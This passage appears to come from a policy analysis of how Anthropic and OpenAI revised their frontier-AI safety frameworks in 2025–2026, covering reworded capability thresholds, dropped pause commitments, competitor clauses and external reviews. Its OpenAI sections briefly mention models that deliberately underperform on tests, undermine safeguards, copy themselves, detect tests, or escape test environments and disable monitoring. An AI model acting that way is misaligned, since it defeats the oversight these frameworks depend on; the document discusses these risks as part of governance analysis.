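The 2024 clause applied only if a less careful rival was at or near a threshold. Anthropic is now willing to reach a threshold first, which Mowshowitz objects to and which even a careful reader of the clause would not have expected. Anthropic said the situation it feared had not arisen, so it probably could not have used the old clause in February 2026, and it changed the rule instead.

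Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise just because it had made it. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought it right to abandon it, but said people should still hold the company to account. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break its word. He also argued that the company should now say it "intends" to do things and stop calling them commitments. This seems reasonable to ask, since a company can have good reasons to withdraw a promise and still owe something to the people who believed it.

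### Does the argument justify the change?

The collective action argument justifies an exception to the promise to pause. If a reckless rival is about to build a dangerous model anyway, a pause by Anthropic might do little good and some harm, and a rule shouldn't require one regardless. But Anthropic's policy had contained such an exception since October 2024. The company needs other arguments to justify going further and no longer pausing by default.

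The best of these reasons concerns honesty, because a company that must pause as soon as it declares a model dangerous has an incentive not to say so. GovAI compares three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time comes, or drop it and explain why. Williams and Freund prefer the third, partly because the second would tempt the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They never thought a pause was likely, and their view of the revision, unfavourable at first, became more positive.

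The temptation remains in version 3.0, however, because Anthropic can still go ahead by arguing that its marginal risk is small. The new approval rule could have worked just as well in the old policy. Anthropic would have paused by default, and the board and the Trust would have had to approve any exception and publish the reasons. Karnofsky considered holding the new policy back until the company needed the exception, and said this would not obviously have been wrong. He decided against it, in part because staff needed to know whether to work towards achievable goals or towards whatever would make the risk very low. That is a reasonable management concern, but it has little to do with what other companies do.

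Competition also does not explain why Anthropic made so few commitments that were easy to keep. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval for every model above a certain capability. Neither would have made it lose its lead. They also worry that other companies will cite the revision as a reason to weaken their own commitments, which would make Anthropic's prediction about its rivals partly self-fulfilling.

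Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change in October 2026. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had listed nine reasons he doubted what the company stood for, including that it had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei answered on October 21 with nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. He argued that a company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his defence of the policy change as a need for flexibility.

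Amodei gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which the company had in February 2026 but did not release generally until June, when stronger protections against cyberattacks were ready. He thought the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This shows that Anthropic will sometimes wait when no promise requires it to, and that it loses ground by waiting, as the fourth step of its argument predicts. The delay was a much smaller sacrifice than a pause in training, since selected partners could use the models for cyber defence in the meantime. Because Anthropic chose when to wait and for how long, outsiders cannot infer from this example what it would do if it stood to lose more by waiting.

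Williams and Freund point out that if only collective action can make a pause worthwhile, Anthropic should be pressing hard for rules that bind everyone. Amodei could cite the company's support for California's safety law, SB 53. But Calvin wrote during a dispute over a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and arguably likely to make a dangerous release harder to prevent. Mowshowitz found it stronger than the rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law at all. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

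The following month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. By then, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused for a long time at real cost to itself.

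## How did Anthropic respond as its 2026 models came close to its thresholds?

On November 10, 2026, less than nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. By then it had reworded that threshold three times that year and had also changed the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. On November 30 it announced that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late, a delay Dario Amodei called voluntary.

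### Five wordings of one threshold

Anthropic added the automated R&D threshold in version 2.0 because a model that speeds up AI research could bring changes faster than the company could test for them. It also thought this ability might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. Anthropic has changed the threshold's definition in four later versions.

| Version | What meets the threshold |
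|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Lower level: a model can fully automate entry-level AI research. Upper level: it can dramatically speed up effective scaling |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI makes overall progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be |
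| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much |

The lower level in version 2.1 was the first to cause difficulty. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that a crossing was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed, Anthropic would have had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. The company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the Opus 4.6 report on February 10 as well.

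Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower level. Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year, so the trouble with Opus 4.6 probably didn't cause it. But Anthropic no longer had an AI research threshold that its models were about to reach. Anthropic acknowledges in the current policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, and the level it removed fits that description.

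Readers soon noticed that the new wording was ambiguous, because it could refer to either researchers' productivity or the rate of progress. If AI tools doubled the work each researcher could do, but experiments still had to wait for computing power, models might improve only a third faster. In version 3.1 Anthropic chose the rate of progress as the measure, which is the harder one to meet in this example.

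Anthropic wrote on its website that neither the new definition nor the other update in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance, but it acknowledged in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) that the new definition involved "some substantive changes". One of them was that version 3.0 compared current progress with a past period, whereas version 3.1 compared it with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research. Nobody can observe that rate once AI is contributing a lot, so staff have to estimate it.

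### When 9 becomes 81, and when it stays at 9

In the policy's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale has to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year rather than 18-fold. The 2025 policy used the same arithmetic.

The same numbers can illustrate a case that version 3.4 excludes. If a chip shortage stopped computing power from growing, effective scale would grow only threefold a year without AI's help, from better algorithms alone. But if AI doubled the pace of work on algorithms, they would become nine times as efficient in a year instead of three times, and effective scale would still grow ninefold.

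This would probably have met the threshold under version 3.1, because growth is twice as fast as it would have been without AI (two years of threefold growth in one). It does not meet the threshold under version 3.4, because growth must also be twice the fastest pace the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. That would take 81-fold growth. Anthropic also now requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, rather than only that it "could lead" to it.

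The company said it did this because it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then does the same. If gains from AI only make up for a slowdown elsewhere, one could expect the trend to continue without accelerating. Version 3.0 would also have excluded this case because it compared progress with the past, so the July change partly restored the February rule.

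The argument depends on the slowdown lasting, though. If the chip shortage ended and computing power tripled again, total growth would rise from ninefold to 27-fold, one and a half times the old pace, even though AI's contribution had not changed. That is still well short of 81-fold, but Anthropic would have no lower threshold to use as an early warning.

Some of the danger also depends on how much of the research AI does, regardless of how fast the research moves overall. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may lose visibility" over processes that people then struggle to understand and control. That could happen even if progress didn't speed up. The July revision raised the threshold and so loosened the policy on AI's share of the research, even if it also made the definition fit the company's purpose better.

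### What else moves with the threshold

The "highly capable" label depends on this threshold, and the label determines when outside reviews are required and when the two competitor commitments that can force a delay apply. By raising this one threshold, Anthropic made all of these duties apply later.

The delay matters most for the reviewers, because Anthropic can set the terms of a review case by case until reviews are required. In a required review, it may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or preserve its legal rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the reviewer, who must protect confidential information but is otherwise free to publish.

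In their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. However, they worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

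Version 3.2, issued in April, partly made up for the high bar by letting the Trust request a review of any Risk Report, or of one section, however capable the models are. The review need not be public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported after the August Risk Report that the Trust had not yet used this power. Separately, METR was reviewing parts of the reports by agreement with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated R&D and expected Anthropic to change the public version afterwards.

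### The models it held back without a threshold

Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models until June while it prepared stronger protections against cyberattacks, though none of its thresholds required this. Its table of thresholds covers known and novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated R&D, but not cyberattacks.

In April, partway through this delay, Anthropic added a statement to version 3.1 that it might pause development or release even when none of the competitor commitments applied. Anthropic pointed out that it had always been free to do so. The statement may reassure readers who thought the February rewrite meant Anthropic would never pause, but it gives them no way to predict when Anthropic would pause.

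None of the four revisions between April and July added a threshold for cyberattacks either. Anthropic had found a danger that its policy didn't cover, and had thought it serious enough to give up part of its lead over rivals. That would normally be a good reason to write a rule, so that staff and outsiders would know what protections the next such model needed. Without one, the company could release a model that is better at hacking, give it weaker protections, and still comply with its thresholds.

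### Substituting for an expert

In version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It said the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about.

| | Versions 3.0 to 3.2 | Version 3.3 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Help the model gives | Significantly helps threat actors | Can stand in for scarce experts throughout the work |
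| Who gets the help | For example, expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

A team with several million dollars and a few recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes, using the best AI models of 2023, would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop a new weapon. A model meets the new threshold if it can take that specialist's place from the design of the weapon to its use. A model that saves the team two years of work is a significant help and could have met the old threshold, but it does not meet the new one if the team still needs the specialist.

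A model must give more help than before to cross the threshold, but the harm involved can be smaller, since a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 now counts and previously did not. The new definition is also more specific, so staff have less room to decide what "significantly" means.

In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Such uplift would have met the old threshold if the weapons in question could do far more damage than COVID-19, so the rewording may have changed the result.

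Crossing the threshold would have called for wider ASL-3 protections and briefings for policymakers, but not an outside review, which only the AI research threshold triggers. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one public model during the year. Its policy allows the details of ASL-3 protections to change as long as the protections remain at least as robust, so whether this change complied depends on the model's other protections.

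### A factor of just under two

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was the first full assessment under the reworded thresholds. It gives each of the two changes its own heading near the front, which makes them much easier to find than the changes the company left out of its 2024 changelog. Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports but welcomed this one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he writes that the company revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

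Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to its production systems. It judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and concluded that it had not met the threshold. It rated the risk from automated R&D as low. But according to a news item carried by Webull, Anthropic also lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that better models no longer got noticeably better scores.

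The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean about 76-fold growth in a year, compared with the 81-fold growth that meets the threshold.

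In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

Version 3.4 had taken effect on July 8, a week before that date. The revision probably did not decide the result, though the timing looks convenient. Anthropic estimated that it was also just short of the old test, which required only that AI had doubled the pace. But an estimate that close could have fallen on either side, and under version 3.1 the company would have had one less argument for saying that it had not reached the threshold.

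### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic was already carrying out some of the plans tied to the threshold. It had launched its ambitious security research projects by April. On October 6, almost three months early, it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, and it removed that goal from its roadmap on October 19. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic compared the system with the bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters from April to September.

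On October 26, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, the company added that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Three days later METR published a longer study, based on extensive access to private data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports its main finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. With the policy's ninefold baseline, that range corresponds to growth of about 17-fold to 729-fold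 a year, so the evidence is consistent with the models falling clearly short of the threshold or far exceeding it.

The threshold requires the acceleration to come from AI, and it is also hard to tell how much of it does. Anthropic was buying far more computing power at the same time, which speeds up progress whether people or AI do the research. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the company's third-quarter loss to such purchases.

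Outsiders had to rely on METR's judgement of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep rivals from using the information to speed up their own work. This may well be a good reason, since publishing such methods could worsen the race that worries Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the private evidence, compared the published study with the policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

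Anthropic then published two statements that seem to conflict. On November 9, it wrote in the document accompanying its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. On November 10, Anthropic wrote in a second amendment to the share filing that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner, who compared the filings, found no separate announcement.

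Both statements can be true, because the threshold counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Including expectations is reasonable because benchmarks measure finished models, which reflect research done months earlier, and Anthropic admits that it has missed an acceleration before. A company that waited for proof might act only once AI was doing much of the work.

But a threshold that depends on a forecast also gives the company that sets it more discretion. Anthropic redacted some of its forecasts from METR's study, and it didn't tell investors which models it had in mind, how much faster they would make its research, or when. It used that discretion cautiously in November, much as it did when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 before it was sure the model needed it. If Anthropic later decided that no acceleration was coming, outsiders would find that decision just as hard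 to check.

### What the finding required

The finding triggered only Anthropic's own plans for the threshold, such as logging all critical AI development. It did not require the company to stop anything, and the policy sets no deadline for finishing the planned work. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the finding's implications and that more reports would follow.

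It is unclear whether Anthropic must now get an external review. Its plan for the threshold includes Risk Reports with external review, but the detailed rule applies only if a report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its finding on models it expected to build, so it could argue that it has no such model yet. It would be odd for a company to meet its highest threshold without having any highly capable models, and the next revision should settle whether a review is required.

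The competitor commitments are less ambiguous on this point because they also cover highly capable models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". Whether they require a delay depends on Anthropic's rivals. Amodei called the later delay voluntary, which suggests that the company did not think the commitments required it.

Under version 2.2, a similar finding about a model would have required Anthropic either to have security against theft by states, which Karnofsky thought it could not achieve in time without a long pause, or to rely on the old competitor clause. Anthropic reached this threshold in less than nine months, well within the two years its leaders had in mind in February. The February revision is the main reason it could keep developing models without asking for an exception.

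The policy also did not require Anthropic to announce the finding in November. The next Risk Report was not due until about February 2027, although the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

Anthropic amended its share filing again on November 17 (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Two days later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. That part is most likely the plans that apply once Anthropic meets the automated R&D threshold.

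Techkoll also reported that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic's own filing gives the critics some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes the company's claim that it would lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the company is trying hard to reach one of its own warning thresholds.

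### A delay of six weeks

News organisations described the November 30 announcement differently. Eadicicco reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported a pause in the release of the next model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training.

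Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The next model will presumably come out later, but customers can still use all the current ones. In the Mythos case, by contrast, Anthropic held back models it had already built.

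Amodei wanted to use the delay to improve the security of the model weights and the models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. It will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Amodei may extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

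If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve, so the delay means giving up more progress than the same delay would have two years earlier. Investors did not seem worried, and Nolan reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence about the financial effects of a delay, but it fits poorly with the idea that investors will punish a developer for slowing down a little. The transfer of staff is probably a better sign of commitment than the delay, because outsiders cannot check whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November.

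The decision is also in tension with the case Anthropic made in February against pausing alone. In October, Mowshowitz took the share filing to mean that the company would not slow down without the rest of the industry. A month later, it briefly slowed down on its own. Amodei still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop or pause AI development altogether, and wants legislation to set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. He presents Anthropic's actions as first steps towards following such rules voluntarily, and hopes to formalise them over time.

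Anthropic has not yet written the six-week delay or the 14-day wait into its policy. It updated its policy page on December 2, but the version in force is still 3.4, from July. Anthropic can therefore end either measure without a board vote or a changelog entry.

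## What did OpenAI change when it rewrote its framework in 2025?

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, five weeks before Anthropic first used ASL-3. OpenAI said none of its models could yet pose a severe risk, even without safeguards, but it expected this to change soon. The company dropped two of the framework's four risk levels, stopped tracking persuasion, and added a competitor clause.

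### Four levels, scored twice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included self-copying and AI research. Staff were to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category.

OpenAI was to score each model twice, first without safeguards and then with them. The first score, which also covered versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, determined how tightly OpenAI had to guard the weights. OpenAI could release a model only if its second score was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that score was high or lower.

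Suppose a model could guide someone with one introductory biology course through making a known pathogen. It would score high at first, but OpenAI could release it if refusals and filters lowered the score to medium.

The second score was the weak point because staff were to get it by running the same capability tests on the protected model. A model trained to refuse would refuse the test questions and look safe, even if a determined user could quickly get around the refusals. In version 2, OpenAI called this approach flawed and replaced it with two reports. The Capabilities Report covers what a model can do when it hardly ever refuses. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could occur, matches each with protections, gives evidence that the protections work, and estimates the remaining risk. The evidence might include how much effort expert attackers needed to get past the protections.

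OpenAI now asks for better evidence. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog, considers this a real improvement but objects that it is unclear how much evidence is enough. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that could apply to any danger and leaves OpenAI more room to decide whether it has enough evidence. The old pass mark, "medium", had a public definition. In biology, it meant that a model helped existing experts make a known weapon.

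### High and Critical

OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because it had not used them in its operations. A model now reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. High models need safeguards before release and security controls during development. Critical models also need safeguards during development.

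Removing the medium level left outsiders with less information, because a harmless model and one just short of High now get the same label. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz regrets the change because the four levels made it easier to compare models and see how close they were to danger. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue that the removal also encourages OpenAI to release models with medium capabilities for severe harm. The beta already allowed such releases, though, and OpenAI had released its o1 model with medium ratings for biological and chemical weapons and for persuasion.

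OpenAI also moved the lines between the levels, and not all in the same direction:

| What a model can do | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Help an expert make a new but fairly weak biological weapon | High | Below High |
| Enable anyone, even without training, to make a known biological weapon | Critical | High |
| Attack unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, but not in all software | High | Critical |
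| Survive and copy itself in the wild with little instruction | Critical | No level set |

The changes to the biology thresholds were mixed, although Mowshowitz thought the thresholds had become stronger. They are stronger in one respect, since OpenAI now compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021 and so can't dismiss that help because other recent chatbots offer the same. But two abilities that used to call for a stricter response no longer do.

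The cybersecurity change is more clearly a tightening, and it may have affected OpenAI's decision to designate its first Critical model in September 2026. *Path to Astra* describes the model's ability to exploit flaws across many well-protected systems, which might not have met the beta framework's standard of "all software projects".

In the beta, a model reached the Critical level for AI research when it could do the research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed. In version 2, it must either be a superhuman research scientist or produce a generation of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. At that pace, waiting three months for confirmation would allow about three more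 generations, or roughly 60 weeks of progress at the 2024 rate. Mowshowitz makes the same calculation and concludes that the warning would come far too late. OpenAI calls the faster pace a lagging indicator and treats the superhuman researcher as the leading one, but "superhuman" is a higher bar than "autonomous". Mowshowitz had already found the Critical thresholds too high in his review of the beta, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023).

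### Five tests for a risk

In version 2, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for AI to cause the harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the abilities that matter.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale that OpenAI defines as severe.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
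- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to undo it.

Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. OpenAI put five other abilities into new research categories: acting alone over long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests, self-copying, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. It promised to study these abilities and develop tests for them, but set no High or Critical levels.

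The change matters most for self-copying. Under the beta, OpenAI would have had to stop developing a model that could survive and replicate in the wild unless safeguards lowered its score. Version 2 lists a different response, which is to make self-copying a tracked category, so OpenAI would be writing the rule when it already had the model. The company said its understanding of the threat was too immature for a full category. That may be true, but a risk that is hard to measure can still be large.

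Persuasion was the most controversial removal. In the beta, a model was rated high risk if it was as persuasive as someone who could sway a whole country, and critical if it could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI now says that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria and that many of the problems it raises need society-wide solutions. The company handles the risk through its usage policies, rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse.

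The experts interviewed for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) disagreed about the downgrading of persuasion. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher thought usage rules were a reasonable substitute, since persuasion is hard to test before release. Stein-Perlman also thought the removal was right, though he worried about models that manipulate or deceive.

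Mowshowitz makes the best objection, arguing that persuasion could be irremediable because the people it worked on wouldn't want to undo it. This applies much better to the old critical level than to ordinary propaganda, which others can expose and answer. OpenAI could have kept that level and dropped the rest. It cited no evidence that persuasion had become less dangerous. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to show how it meets California and EU rules, does cover harmful manipulation.

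### Misaligned models inside the company

The beta's only sentence on misalignment required OpenAI, at the critical level, to have dependable evidence that a model would not start critically dangerous tasks unless told to. Under version 2, if a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment in place before using it widely in-house. A misaligned model with those skills might break out of its test environment or disable the monitoring OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

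This is probably the most valuable addition, but it is narrow. When a model reaches High in AI self-improvement, the only measures the framework clearly requires are security controls, even though OpenAI's staff will want to constantly use a model that is good at AI research. Stein-Perlman tentatively wishes the framework also required safeguards against misalignment at that level.

He also doubts some of the evidence that OpenAI would accept. The company can argue that a model is aligned, that it follows instructions, that monitors would catch it, or that it lacks the access to do harm. For each way the model could cause harm, one good argument can be enough. Tests of behaviour can support the first two claims. But if a model did something catastrophic once in every 100,000 actions, a test of 1,000 actions would have only about a 1% chance of catching it, while staff who ran the model for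 ten million actions would see it happen about 100 times. A model that could detect tests would be even harder to catch.

### If a rival has weaker safeguards

The 2025 framework lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires in a tracked category if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in that category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change will not meaningfully raise overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

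OpenAI doesn't have to name the rival or let an outsider check the comparison. Mowshowitz would require both, partly because two companies could each claim the other was reckless.

Suppose a rival's filters stop half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95%. OpenAI could cut its own figure to 60% if it judged that attackers would use the rival's model anyway. Other developers with the same clause could do the same. The clause would keep all of these companies above 50%, but their safeguards could end up only slightly better than the rival's.

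Press coverage made the clause sound looser than it is. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but the rival must also lack comparable safeguards, and OpenAI may only weaken its own safeguards, within the three conditions. They also reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. That was true of the score after safeguards, but High and Critical in version 2 describe what a model can do before safeguards, so much of the apparent jump from medium to critical comes from comparing two different scales.

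OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), caused part of the confusion. Critics seized on one sentence in it, which Goldman and Kahn quote, saying that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system. The next sentence gives most of the conditions for doing so. But the announcement mentions only systems that a rival releases, while the framework also counts those a rival has developed but not released. The announcement also omits the framework's promise to share supporting information.

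Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom. Stein-Perlman liked the clause because it might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, but did not trust the company to stay more protective than its rivals.

Neither discusses a second way for competition to affect OpenAI's decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and the public evidence about their safeguards. It does this in ordinary reviews, where none of the clause's three conditions applies. OpenAI could therefore reach a more lenient judgement because of its rivals without invoking the clause or telling the public.

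### Stopping at Critical

If a model reaches the Critical level in any tracked category, version 2 directs OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI must also meet that standard, because the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The halt clause alone would let OpenAI resume once it had specified the safeguards and controls.

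The halt in version 2 is stricter than the beta's rule because the beta explicitly let work that improved safety continue. It is also vaguer, because the beta's rule covered the model in question, whereas "further development" in version 2 could mean work on that model or all work on more capable ones. OpenAI also replaced a defined score with a standard that did not exist yet. It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, after finding that a model might have reached that level.

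### New evidence or competition?

OpenAI gave four reasons for the rewrite: stronger models would need more planning, more frequent releases needed faster tests, more companies were building frontier models, and everyone had learned from experience. The table matches each main change to its most likely reason, even where OpenAI didn't state one.

| Change in version 2 | Looser on | Tighter on | Likeliest reason |
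|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion no longer tracked | Range | None | New criteria |
| Low and medium levels dropped | Openness | None | Experience |
| Research categories | Range, for self-copying and nuclear weapons | Range, for underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards | New criteria |
| Thresholds redrawn | Height of the threshold, for AI research and some biology | Height of the threshold, for cybersecurity | Better understanding of threats |
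| Separate safeguards reports | Discretion | Standard of evidence | Experience, expected capabilities |
| Protection against misaligned models in internal use | None | Range, strength of safeguards | Expected capabilities |
| Tests before release, instead of at every doubling of effective compute | Standard of evidence, discretion | None | How models improve |
| Unwritten standard replaces a score at Critical | Discretion | None | Expected capabilities |
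| Competitor clause | Strength of safeguards, discretion | None | Competition |
| Outside audits only when OpenAI sees a need | Standard of evidence, discretion | None | Past practice |

The evidence on capability was mostly OpenAI's forecast that it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science". The forecast held up well. OpenAI later recalled in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening safeguards in June 2025 because its models were approaching High capability in biology. By December it was planning as though new models could reach High, according to Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025).

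The new testing schedule was better justified. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could improve without a major training run, so testing at every doubling of compute might miss their gains. But OpenAI could have kept the old trigger as a minimum. It also chose to release models more often, probably in part because of competition, though OpenAI did not say so.

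Only the competitor clause was clearly a response to competition, and it too was based on a forecast, since OpenAI named no rival that had released a dangerous system without safeguards. Rivals also influenced the rewrite by example, as OpenAI based its five criteria partly on Meta's framework, and its two reports parallel Anthropic's.

The weaker rule on audits fits neither explanation. In the beta, OpenAI promised that independent outsiders would audit its scores and safeguards. It also promised tests on fine-tuned models, but version 2 mentions fine-tuning only as an example for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring those tests. OpenAI's list of changes omits both revisions.

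Stein-Perlman says OpenAI had ignored both promises, and calls the new wording on audits weaker but more honest. If OpenAI did ignore them, the rewrite changed little about OpenAI's behavior, and the company had no experience of its own to show that the audits weren't worth doing.

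## What did OpenAI do when a model reached its highest capability level?

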